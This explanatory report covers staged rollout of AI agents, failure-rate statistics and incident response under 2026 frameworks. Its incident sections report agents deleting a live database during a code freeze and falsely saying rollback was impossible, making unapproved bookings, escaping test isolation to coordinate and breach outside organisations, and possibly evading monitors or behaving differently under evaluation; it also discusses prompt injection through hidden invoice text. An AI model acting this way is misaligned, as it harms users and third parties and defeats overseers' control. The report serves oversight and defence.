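Singapore's IMDA recommends gradual rollout because deployers cannot test every outcome in advance. It suggests controlling who uses the agent, which tools it can use and which systems it can reach. At first, the manufacturer might let only trained clerks use the agent, connect it only to approved tools, and keep it to lower-risk internal systems. Each of these limits can change separately. Giving 12 more clerks access doesn't give the agent new permissions, but the new users may phrase requests in ways that nobody has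 tested. IMDA does not specify what evidence should trigger each expansion.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend increasing an agent's access and autonomy in phases, and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand them and when to roll them back. They want developers to test an agent at several levels of autonomy, and with different tools and models, before anyone relies on it. They also want safeguards that stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier work by itself. Without such safeguards, the invoice agent might do this by asking another agent to release a payment.

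The agencies also recommend trust scores, which fall when an agent behaves anomalously, but give no formula. A score based only on accuracy could mislead, because an agent that handles 999 invoices correctly and sends one payment to a fraudster would score 99.9%. A better score would weight errors by the harm they cause, or let a single serious error override the rest of the agent's record. An attacker could also let a hijacked agent behave well until its score gave it access to something valuable.

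The World Economic Forum offers the fullest procedure. It compares introducing an agent to bringing in a new employee, whose responsibilities grow with performance. A deployment passes through design, preparation and live operation, and each phase ends with a "phase gate", where the organisation must meet conditions it set earlier. Separate "promotion gates" govern any later increase in autonomy or authority.

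The Forum recommends starting with work where errors do little harm and are easy to reverse, and where people already agree on what a good result looks like. Matching invoices to orders is one example. Before the agent goes live, the organisation tests it in a sandbox that resembles the real system and checks what happens when a tool fails or an attacker interferes. The deployment owner and the risk owner then sign the release. To expand the agent's authority later, the organisation needs new test results, stable behaviour in real use and new signatures.

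The evidence must cover usefulness as well as safety. The manufacturer might measure how much the agent speeds up invoice processing and compare its accuracy with a clerk's. An agent that never makes a wrong payment because it refers every invoice to Ana would pass a safety test, but the manufacturer would have little reason to give it more autonomy. The Forum leaves the thresholds to each organisation.

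*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help, while an observer watches and can stop it. At the drafting stage the clerk is an approver, and at the small-payment stage she becomes an observer. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a very capable agent can still operate at a low level of autonomy. A company can use these levels to describe its stages, but they don't include a rule for moving between them.

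The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published the Agentic Trust Framework in 2026. It names its four levels after job grades: intern, junior, senior and principal. An intern agent observes, a junior agent recommends actions for people to approve, and agents at higher levels can act with less supervision. Promotion depends on time at a level, performance, security testing, business value, incident history and formal approval.

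| Scheme | What increases | Who decides on promotion | Criteria for promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA | Users, tools and systems | The organisation, with product teams planning the phases | None in figures |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Access and autonomy | Operators, using continuous evaluation | None in figures |
| World Economic Forum | Scope, authority and autonomy | Deployment owner and risk owner | Measurable, but each organisation sets the figures |
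| Feng and colleagues | Autonomy, as the user's role shrinks | Left open | None |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Autonomy, by job grade | Stakeholders who approve the promotion | Closest to a ready-made measurable test |

A minimum period at each level is easy to check, but the number of tasks matters more. In four weeks, an agent that handles two disputes a day builds a record of 40 cases, while one that handles 200 invoices a day builds a record of 4,000.

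### What a clean record proves

Suppose the invoice agent fails on each invoice with an unknown probability *p*, and the failures are independent. The probability of *n* invoices in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

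*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if an agent completes n runs without a failure, the upper 95% confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 100 failures in the next 10,000 invoices. Bringing the bound down to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs. A manufacturer that handles 200 invoices a day would need 15 working days to reach that number, while a company that handles 20 a day would need 150.

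The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero. But the manufacturer has to choose a payment limit without knowing the true rate, so the bound is a sensible basis for the limit.

The calculation also shows why larger payments need a longer record. Suppose each failure loses the whole payment, and the manufacturer can tolerate losing €5,000 over 10,000 payments. With a limit of €500, it can accept 10 failures, or a rate of 0.1%, which requires 3,000 clean runs. With a limit of €5,000, it can accept only one failure, or a rate of 0.01%, which requires 30,000. In general, if *N* is the number of future payments, *L* the limit on each and *B* the tolerable loss, the number of clean runs required is about

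*n* ≈ 3*NL*/*B*

A tenfold increase in the limit therefore requires ten times as many clean runs. With a €500 limit, the agent releases about 100 payments a day, so it would need 300 working days to build the record for the fourth stage.

One failure raises the bound from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. If the agent makes one serious error in 3,000 drafts, the failure rate could be as high as 0.16%. The manufacturer would need about 4,700 drafts in total, with no further errors, to bring the bound back to 0.1%. It should also find the cause, since the same fault could affect many later invoices.

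### Why a record can look better than the agent

The rule of three assumes that someone notices every failure. If clerks catch only a share *d* of the agent's errors, the bound becomes about 3/(*nd*). With 3,000 apparently clean drafts and clerks who catch half of the errors, the failure rate could be as high as 0.2% instead of 0.1%. If the clerks caught only 14%, about the share of dangerous commands that the testers rejected in Anthropic's experiment, it could be as high as 0.7%.

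This problem can grow as the record gets longer, because automation bias may lead a clerk to check less carefully after many good drafts. The record then looks clean partly because she misses errors. At the read-only stage, the manufacturer can avoid this by having a clerk process each invoice without seeing the agent's answer. At the drafting stage, it can plant wrong drafts to estimate how many the clerks catch.

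The rule also assumes independent runs, but many invoices resemble one another. If 3,000 invoices come from 30 suppliers that each use one template, the agent has handled closer to 30 different problems than 3,000. A supplier with a new format, currency or discount scheme could expose a fault in the agent that none of those invoices triggered. Before promotion, the manufacturer should check that the record covers the kinds of invoice the agent will handle at the next stage.

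Fraud is a harder case because it is rare and fraudsters adapt. If one invoice in 10,000 contains a hidden instruction, a run of 3,000 has about a 74% chance of containing none. In that case, a clean record provides no evidence that the agent resists prompt injection. Planting test attacks helps, but only for the kinds of attack the testers thought of.

Luck matters too when a company tests many agents. An agent that fails on 1% of invoices has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 without a failure. If 20 departments each test such an agent, about one will pass. A poor agent will also pass eventually if one department resets the count after every failure and keeps trying. Both mistakes are easy to make when managers want to automate and nobody records the failed trials.

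### After a new model, tool or permission

A record of 3,000 drafts covers one agent doing one job. If the manufacturer replaces the model, the failure rate may change, because the new model can make mistakes the old one never made. It may perform better on average but worse on the invoices that matter most. The old record still gives some reason for confidence, especially if the vendor changed little, but the manufacturer can no longer use it to calculate a bound on the failure rate.

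A new tool can change the agent's behaviour even on familiar work. If the manufacturer connects the agent to a currency service, the agent may start converting amounts that are already in euros. The tool also gives outsiders another way to send text to the agent.

New permissions make new failures possible. While the agent only drafts payments, it cannot pay an invoice twice, but once it can release them, it may send a payment, get no answer because the bank's connection has timed out, and send it again. Its 3,000 correct drafts don't show how it will handle a timeout. The third stage therefore begins with a limit on the daily total as well as on each payment.

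The frameworks deal with this by tying approval to a version. The World Economic Forum wants test evidence to identify the exact system that produced it, and a new review whenever the tools, authority, scope or context change, or after incidents or drift in the agent's behaviour. Under its framework, each deployment is authorised separately, so an agent approved to pay suppliers would start again if the manufacturer moved it to payroll. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the updated framework recommends strong change management because small modifications can have larger effects as a system becomes more complex.

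To avoid starting from nothing after every change, the manufacturer could keep its 3,000 invoices and run them through the new version overnight in a sandbox, comparing the results with the known correct payments. This would quickly expose many regressions, which are cases that the old version handled correctly and the new one does not. It would not test new kinds of invoice or how a real bank or supplier responds. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that models may behave differently under evaluation, so good sandbox results are a reason to shorten the next trial but not to skip it.

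More realistic tests carry their own risks. IMDA tells deployers to weigh realism against the danger of giving an agent real tools too early, and the July attack on Hugging Face began in an evaluation that was meant to be isolated.

Frequent model updates may prevent the agent from reaching the fourth stage. If the vendor replaces the model every two months, the agent releases about 4,000 small payments under each version, far short of 30,000. The manufacturer could ask the vendor to keep an old version running, but it would miss improvements and perhaps security fixes. It could also keep requiring a person to approve payments above €500. Or it could make the agent's failure rate matter less by having a separate program refuse any payment whose amount or account differs from the order and the ledger. Model updates don't change that program, so its record still applies after each one.

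### From short tasks to long ones

Success on routine invoices is also weak evidence that an agent can handle longer work. Suppose an agent fails on 0.1% of invoices that take ten steps each. If errors at each step are independent, its error rate per step is about 0.01%. It would then fail on about 1% of disputed deliveries that take 100 steps each. The real failure rate is probably higher, because the steps in a dispute are also harder.

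METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how models' reliability falls as tasks get longer. Its researchers give models tasks, most of them in software, and record how long skilled people need for the same tasks. They fit a curve relating each model's success rate to this human working time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. The 80% horizon is defined the same way for an 80% success rate, so it is always shorter.

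A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be very far apart. When METR first measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it estimated a 50% horizon of nearly five hours but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and cautioned that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. A 50% horizon of 16 hours means that the model would fail half of the tasks of that length. Even an 80% success rate would be far too low for an agent that pays suppliers without supervision.

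These figures are a reason to specify the length and type of task in a promotion, as well as the permissions. They do not predict how often the invoice agent will fail, because METR's tasks are mostly about software and a company can break a long job into short pieces with checks in between. The manufacturer could sensibly let the agent pay matched invoices by itself but send Ana any dispute that would take a clerk more than half an hour to resolve, until the agent has built a separate record on disputes.

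### How experienced users supervise Claude Code

Many people widen an agent's autonomy without any formal scheme. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with agents in Claude Code and through the service other companies use to build on Anthropic's models. It used a tool designed to protect users' privacy.

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* reports that new users of Claude Code turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from a user's message until the agent stops working.

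Anthropic sees this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the user goes from approver to observer. But part of the rise in interruptions may occur because users who have switched off approval prompts can no longer reject a bad action at the prompt and have to interrupt the agent instead.

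The study doesn't show that experienced users gave the agent the right amount of freedom. People who had bad experiences may have stopped using Claude Code, which would leave more trusting users among those with many sessions. Experienced users may also work on different tasks. A higher rate of interruption doesn't measure how many harmful actions users missed. Anthropic's later experiment with planted commands suggests that people who approve many actions become less careful, so fatigue could explain some of the shift.

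Interrupting an agent, like sending an alert after it acts, works better for code than for payments. A programmer can stop the agent and restore the earlier version of a file, but the manufacturer cannot do the same with payments unless it holds them for a while before sending them.

The longest turns in Claude Code, those at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. The growth was smooth across model releases. Better models alone would probably have caused a jump at each release, so Anthropic concludes that users were also becoming more willing to let the agent work. The figure later fell to about 42 minutes, possibly because people had returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

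Among its own staff, Anthropic found that the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic describes a "deployment overhang", in which models can handle more autonomy than people give them. In support, it cites METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but acknowledges that this is not directly comparable with its own measure. METR's figure is the time a person would need for a task, not the time the model runs, and its tests involve no human interaction or real consequences.

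The staff figures are encouraging, but they do not show that fewer interventions caused the better results. Anthropic released better models during those months, which could have both raised the success rate and reduced the need to intervene. Even a model that could usually handle more autonomy may still need limits for the cases in which it can't.

### Phased deployments in Singapore

Version 1.5 of Singapore's framework describes a deployment that closely follows IMDA's advice on rollout. GovTech, the agency that builds the government's digital services, introduced coding agents in phases. According to Rajah & Tann, a law firm whose head of technology contributed to the update, the first phase covered only GovTech's own employees and low-risk systems. GovTech also barred the agents from connecting to external tools.

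GovTech used this phase to build what a wider rollout would need, including central logging, monitoring and a safe way to connect to approved outside tools. It also attacked the system to test its guardrails, fixed technical faults, made the agents easier to set up, and made approval less mentally demanding for users. These improvements show a benefit of staging that is separate from counting clean runs: the organisation gets better at supervising the agent while little is at stake. Rajah & Tann's account includes no failure rates and no threshold for ending the first phase.

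Moving an agent to the next stage can also depend on having a working control, such as the enforcement system that MSD calls for before allowing its highest levels of autonomy. Three thousand payments without a problem would not justify the move if the manufacturer still had no reliable way to block a bad payment.

Dayos instead bases its three tiers on the type of IT request, so an agent that resets passwords perfectly for a year does not earn permission to change security settings. Fixed tiers avoid judging an agent's fitness for dangerous work by its record on easy work, but they may also keep a person involved long after the evidence shows that the agent does not need one. The manufacturer could combine the two methods by letting the agent earn autonomy on matched invoices while never allowing it to change bank details.

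Workday, which sells software for finance and human resources, uses one agent to help screen job candidates and another to schedule interviews. It tells users at the start that they are dealing with an AI tool and shows them the agent's reasoning. This could make the agent's record more accurate, since a candidate who knows that software arranged an interview may be more likely to report a strange time as a fault.

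### Staged and immediate deployment

No published study appears to have compared staged deployment with immediate deployment of the same agents. The frameworks rest on expert judgement and on practice in other fields. Drug trials start with few volunteers, and software companies often release an update to a small share of users first. The Singaporean case studies show that companies can roll out agents in phases, but the studies have no comparison group.

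A company with 40 similar offices could test staging directly by giving the invoice agent full permissions at once in 20 randomly chosen offices, expanding its permissions in stages in the other 20, and comparing losses, staff time and invoices processed over a year. Measuring rare failures would take many invoices, and the company might reasonably refuse to expose 20 offices to the greater risk. A safer test would compare a fast schedule with a slow one, under the same limit on payments.

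Starting an agent with a low payment limit reduces the possible loss from a fault, whatever its cause, which can be shown without an experiment. Suppose an undiscovered fault affects 1% of the agent's payments. The manufacturer should then expect three failures in the first 300 payments. If each failure loses the whole payment, the three could cost up to €15,000 with a limit of €5,000 per payment, or up to €1,500 with a limit of €500.

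Staging also has drawbacks. If a clerk needs three minutes to check a draft, 3,000 drafts take 150 hours. If the agent makes fewer mistakes than the clerks it replaces, each week of delay leaves more errors in the accounts. A comparison with faster deployment should therefore count the harm from those errors.

An experiment would also have to continue after the last promotion, because some dangers grow with the agent's authority. A fraudster has little reason to attack an agent that can only read invoices. An agent that can pay €5,000 without approval is a much better target, and it built its earlier record when fewer people were trying to deceive it.

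## Stopping agents, undoing their actions and reporting incidents

Stopping the invoice agent prevents further payments but doesn't recover money it has already sent. Once the agent can pay €5,000 without approval, the manufacturer has to be ready both to stop it and to undo any damage. Stopping it requires control over every system it can reach. Undoing the damage requires backups, good records and often help from outsiders, such as the bank that received the money.

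### From alert to restart

Suppose a monitor raises an alert at 10:12 because the invoice agent has sent three payments to a fraudster. The manufacturer first pauses the agent. It has to do this in the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, because telling the model to stop is unreliable. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that such an instruction is worth little if the agent can still use its tools. Pausing the agent is better than deleting it at this point, since deletion could destroy memory and files that an investigator needs.

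The manufacturer then revokes the agent's credentials, because another program may be using them. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?* (2026) warns that an agent may share a token with other automated systems, so nobody can tell which permissions belong to the agent. If the invoice agent shares a token with the program that prints delivery notes, revoking it also stops deliveries, so staff may hesitate to revoke it. Some systems also accept a token until it expires, without checking with the identity service that it is still valid, so a hijacked program can keep using it for a while after it is revoked. The ledger and the bank connection should therefore block the agent's identity as well.

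The agent may also have left work running elsewhere. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that agents can start secondary tasks and other agents that operators do not always see. Help Net Security also lists scheduled jobs and half-finished tasks that the agent has passed to others, and advises sorting this work by whether it is reversible. Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop warned that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that uses several connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The manufacturer would have to list every system that accepts the agent's identity and cut off access to each.

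If an attacker controlled the agent, staff should also search for anything the agent created, such as new access grants, published software and notes for other agents. These examples come from TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga.

Before rebuilding anything, the manufacturer copies the logs and the agent's memory, and records the versions of the agent's model, instructions and tools. The configuration at shutdown is not enough because, as Help Net Security points out, the agent may have made the bad decision on an earlier day, under a different configuration.

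The agent and the data must be restored separately. The Five Eyes agencies recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent so that its operator can return to one that behaved well, but doing so does not correct the ledger. Restoring the whole ledger from the 8:00 backup would remove the agent's false entries along with any genuine ones that clerks have made since. Reversing only the agent's entries preserves the clerks' work, but it requires a log that identifies every entry the agent made.

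To confirm that the agent is contained, staff try the revoked credentials on each system and check that no scheduled job is still running. They restart the agent only after testing the repaired controls, but they should begin notifying others before then. The manufacturer should phone its bank within minutes, while the bank may still be able to hold the money, and tell the three suppliers that their payments will be late.

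### Stopping too late and stopping too much

Participants in the NIST workshop warned that people may be too slow to start this sequence, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Software can pause the agent sooner, but it will raise some false alarms.

A company that can't tell how far a failure has spread may also stop more than it needs to. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that conventional incident response can lead organisations to suspend whole systems unnecessarily, because it doesn't deal adequately with AI decisions that nobody can observe. The institute's own approach assesses whether an organisation can observe and contain an AI system. If the manufacturer knows which agents read the doctored invoice, it can pause those and leave the rest working. The Five Eyes agencies also recommend designing systems so that some functions keep working when others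 fail.

A company can test in advance whether its stop control works. Homeland Security Newswire proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped acting and can no longer reach any system. The proposed drill would include agents working as a team. The manufacturer could measure the time between the order and the last tool call that any system accepted. If that time is 20 minutes, the stop control is too slow for payments, even if it works well on a single agent in a demonstration.

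### Which actions a deployer can reverse

Whether someone can reverse an action often depends on what happens afterwards. A payment is recoverable until the recipient withdraws the money, and a deleted file is recoverable while a backup exists.

| Action | Possible remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a ledger entry | Restore the old value from the log | Decisions that people based on the wrong value |
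| Deleting a file | Restore a backup | Loss of changes made since the backup |
| Sending a payment | Ask the bank to recall it | Loss of money the recipient has withdrawn |
| Sending an email | Send a correction | Whatever the reader has already done |
| Disclosing personal data | Ask recipients to delete it | Copies that nobody can trace |
| Publishing software | Withdraw it | Copies running on other people's computers |
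| Moving a machine | Stop the machine | Injury or damage |

Some actions can't be undone, so the only effective safeguards are those that work beforehand. Nobody can reverse an injury, make a reader forget a message, or recover a file that has no copy. Nor can a company make personal data secret again once strangers have copied it.

A delay can make some of these actions reversible. At the small-payment stage, the invoice agent releases about 100 payments over an eight-hour day, or 12.5 an hour. If *r* is the number of payments per hour, *L* the limit on each and *T* the hours between the first bad payment and the last one that the bank connection accepts, the loss can reach

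*r* × *T* × *L*

If the manufacturer takes two hours to notice and stop the agent, it could lose €12,500 (12.5 payments an hour × 2 hours × €500). If the bank connection holds every payment for three hours before sending it, staff can cancel all 25 payments. The hold has to last longer than detection and shutdown together, so it would not help against a fraud that takes weeks to discover.

### Incidents with deployed agents

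In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a user's live database during a code freeze, a period in which nothing was to change. The user, software investor Jason Lemkin, had been building an application with the agent. He discovered the deletion soon afterwards and described it publicly within days.

The freeze was only an instruction to the agent, and no control outside the model enforced it. The agent could also work directly on live data. Rollback worked, although the agent had told Lemkin it would not. Deployers should therefore test restoration themselves rather than rely on the agent's account of what is possible. Replit's chief executive later announced automatic separation of development databases from live ones, which would prevent the same deletion even if an agent ignored its instructions.

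Another deployed agent harmed someone who was not its user. According to a notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), ABC News reported on 10 August that an AI assistant had made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, so an approval checkpoint was missing or ineffective, and the booking system failed to enforce its own rules. The notice mentions no safeguard that worked. The gym's staff might still have been able to restore the customer's place, since they would have had permissions the agent lacked.

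### Incidents during training and tests

The largest incidents of 2026 involved agents that developers were training or testing. In the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, OpenAI's agents were taking part in a cyber security evaluation. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's August *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

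METR's investigation, also from August, found that about 1,200 supposedly separate agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Three safeguards had failed: the agents' isolation from the internet, their isolation from one another, and the monitoring that should have alerted OpenAI in time. Hugging Face detected the attack itself and disclosed it four days before OpenAI identified the source.

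Notification took much longer in the Australian Medicare case. According to TechRadar, an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare portal run by Services Australia, a government agency, in June 2026, and OpenAI notified Australia 84 days later. Limits on the agent's contact with outside systems were missing or failed, and the article doesn't mention any safeguard that worked. The 84 days include both the time OpenAI took to discover the breach and the time it then took to report it. Better monitoring would shorten the first delay, and a reporting deadline would shorten the second.

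Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during evaluations dating back to April. According to TechRadar, the test machines had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner. The models were told the test was an offline simulation. One model also published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, and stopping the model would not have removed those copies.

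| Incident | Agent's status | Occurred | Discovered | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit database | Deployed | July 2025 | Soon afterwards, by the user | Within days |
| Gym booking | Deployed | By August 2026 | By 10 August | 10 August, by ABC News |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Under test | From April 2026 | By 30 July | 30 July |
| Gemini's three breaches | In training or under test | May 2026 | Confirmed by Google about four months later | By October |
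| Medicare portal | In training or under test | June 2026 | At most 84 days later | To Australia, after 84 days |
| Hugging Face | Under test | 11–13 July 2026 | By 16 July by the victim, 20 July by OpenAI | 16 July by the victim |
| False tip to Philadelphia police by an Anthropic model | In training or under test | 18 July 2026 | 72 days later | By October |

The figures for Medicare, Gemini and Philadelphia come from TechRadar. They suggest that victims need to keep logs for longer than many do. According to the article, logs are typically kept for 90 days. A victim that learned of a breach after 84 days would have six days left to save the earliest entries. If it learned after four months, those entries would already be gone.

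These cases don't measure the risk of an ordinary office agent. OpenAI describes the agents in the Hugging Face attack as research systems with reduced safeguards, and their task was to find security weaknesses. The invoice agent has a different task and, if the manufacturer has set it up properly, tighter limits. But it has access to real accounts, so a single ordinary mistake can cause a loss.

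Lessons from the control failures are easier to apply elsewhere. Replit's customer relied on an instruction to protect a database, and Anthropic wrongly believed its test machines were offline. The manufacturer could make either mistake with a payment system. It can guard against both by having its staff try the forbidden action with harmless data before the agent starts work.

### The ten practices of October 2026

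The US government responded to the summer's incidents with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published on 16 October. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes the voluntary document as the most detailed federal guidance on securing the sandboxes that developers use for tests.

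The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise an operator's policies, controls or security measures. These can be explicit or implicit, but the operator must have imposed them to set the limits of the task or to ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. A "near-miss" is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

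For the invoice agent, the definitions would work roughly as follows.

| Event | Classification |
|---|---|
| The agent splits a €9,000 payment in two to avoid approval | Control incident |
| It tries this, and the bank connection refuses both parts | Probably a near-miss |
| Hidden text in an invoice makes it change a supplier's account | Cybersecurity incident, but not a control incident |
| It misreads €320 as €3,200 and stays within its limits | Neither |

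The ten practices cover five phases.

| Phase | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design technical controls. 2. Prepare the organisation and its staff |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Test and protect the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit and shut down undesired activity |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume |
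| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly |

In the preparation phase, the agencies tell operators to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. They advise operators to limit network access, using an allow list where possible, and to use new infrastructure for each run so that nothing an agent leaves behind reaches the next one. They also advise holding drills and opening a channel through which outsiders can report incidents. Such a channel could matter a great deal, because Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents.

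The National Law Review summarises the detection practices. Operators define each agent's boundary and place decoys called "canaries" beyond it, which raise an alert when an agent touches them. A canary for the invoice agent might be a false supplier account that no genuine task requires. Operators should also assume that an agent's output may contain an attack on the monitor that reads it.

The response practices include automatically shutting down affected runs and pausing similar agents, which may share the fault. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that shutdown policies should also cover cases where monitors stop working or show signs of tampering. The reasoning is the same as for refusing a payment when the program that checks permissions is down. Investigators should keep records of the tool calls that controls rejected as well as those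 that succeeded. People should verify the key facts, and any model that helps should come from a different family than the one under investigation.

Before restarting, operators rebuild from verified versions and check that the new controls would have caught the incident. They can do this by replaying the agent's recorded actions, which is a stronger test than asking the agent to repeat the task, because the agent might behave differently the second time. Someone then documents the decision to restart and the remaining risk.

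Recovery is riskier while a developer is still training its model, because a model penalised only for the misbehaviour that monitors catch may learn to avoid the monitors. The agencies therefore ask for recovery procedures that neither reinforce the original behaviour nor make later misbehaviour harder to detect.

Operators notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, even if those systems were not its final target. They also meet any legal duty to report to government, and can then voluntarily share near-misses and explanations of what the agent did.

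The evidence for these practices is mostly indirect. ExecutiveGov reports that the practices draw on NIST's conventional incident guidance and its experience testing advanced models. Unlike training-safe recovery, revoking credentials and rebuilding from clean copies have a long history in conventional security, so there is good reason to expect them to help with agents.

### Laboratories, deployers and victims

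Mitiga's co-founder argues in TechRadar that the practices neglect the people who most need help. He counts about 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, and says about half reached an outside party. None of those victims was training or evaluating an agent at the time. His company sells security services to businesses like these, so he has a commercial interest in the argument, but the document's audience does differ from the victims he lists.

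The agencies can reply that they wrote that the practices "may also apply to deployers", and that their definition covers actions during an agent's use as well as its development. Practice 8 directly concerns victims. The manufacturer could use much of the advice on access, shutdown and recovery without changes.

However, the permission to apply the practices doesn't include guidance for deployers on how to adapt them. The manufacturer can't preserve the weights of a model it rents and may never see the model's reasoning. According to The Vanguard USA, CISA also describes the audience narrowly, emphasizing advanced agents before deployment and other high-risk systems that are not public.

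Victims have even less control. Hugging Face, for example, could not shut down OpenAI's agents. A victim can revoke the access that an agent used in its systems, search for anything the agent left behind and report the intrusion. TechRadar notes that, under the practices, a laboratory should revoke only the credentials it controls, leaving the rest to the victim. The article advises companies to put notification terms in their contracts with agent vendors. Such terms would help the manufacturer with its own supplier, but Hugging Face would have needed a contract with OpenAI, whose agents it had not hired.

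The agencies exclude prompt injection because they treat an injected action as instructed by the attacker. Existing guidance on cybersecurity incidents already covers attacks, and the agencies do not say that injected actions are harmless or need no response. Separating injected actions from uninstructed ones also helps researchers, who need to know whether an agent departed from its task on its own or followed an attacker's instructions.

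But the manufacturer won't know the cause when the alert arrives at 10:12. A payment to a fraudster looks the same whether the agent invented the account number or copied it from hidden text. If the response plan applies only to control incidents, staff might spend an hour classifying the event while the agent keeps sending payments. A deployer should therefore use the same emergency procedure for both kinds of incident and classify the event after investigating.

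The TechRadar article's complaint about monitoring is more persuasive. The practices list four layers to monitor (the model, the harness, the machine it runs on and the network) but omit identity systems, which show which accounts an agent used and which permissions it received. A deployer often can't inspect a vendor's model or harness, so identity records may be the best ones it has.

The National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, which would make these gaps more important. NIST has begun to address them and, according to MeriTalk, plans guidance on incidents with autonomous agents and an update to its main incident-response publication. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. Together, the two parts could cover both the doctored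 invoice and the agent that evades approval on its own.

### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports help to identify weak safeguards, but they don't measure how often agents fail, because they leave out tasks completed without trouble and failures nobody notices, such as an undetected file leak. Counts also differ between sources. Mitiga's co-founder puts the true number of incidents at over 80 and says the developers disclosed about 30.

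Comparing companies by the number of incidents they report can make a safer company look worse. Suppose one company has 10 incidents and detects 8, while another has 20 and detects 2. If both report every incident they detect, the first reports four times as many incidents, even though it had half as many. A regulator that punished companies for high numbers would discourage them from monitoring for incidents.

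The reports also probably overrepresent incidents that affect people outside the company, because those victims can notice an intrusion and complain, as Hugging Face did. A wrong entry in the manufacturer's own ledger has no outside victim and may never come to light.

Near-misses can supply some of the missing successes. Van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real argue that organisations can learn from cyber attacks that were stopped just in time. They classify these events by whether a person or a system intervened, and by whether the intervention was active or passive. If the bank connection refuses 40 bad payments in a year and clerks catch 2, the manufacturer learns which safeguard stops more of them, but it learns nothing about bad payments that passed both.

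Near-miss reports are mainly useful for learning, while legal notifications serve a different purpose. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes the continuing exchange of safety information among developers, researchers and governments from formal reports to a designated authority. Companies may share near-misses more freely if doing so does not start an enforcement case.

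Reporting duties may become stricter. A US Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA. If the deadline starts at discovery, it would do little about incidents that go undetected for months.

Readers can estimate a failure rate only if a report gives the number of tasks the agents performed and the share of failures that the company's monitoring can detect. For example, the manufacturer could report 3 wrong payments among 30,000 and add that its checks caught 45 of 50 planted errors. That 90% detection rate would suggest between three and four wrong payments in all, provided the planted errors resembled the real ones.
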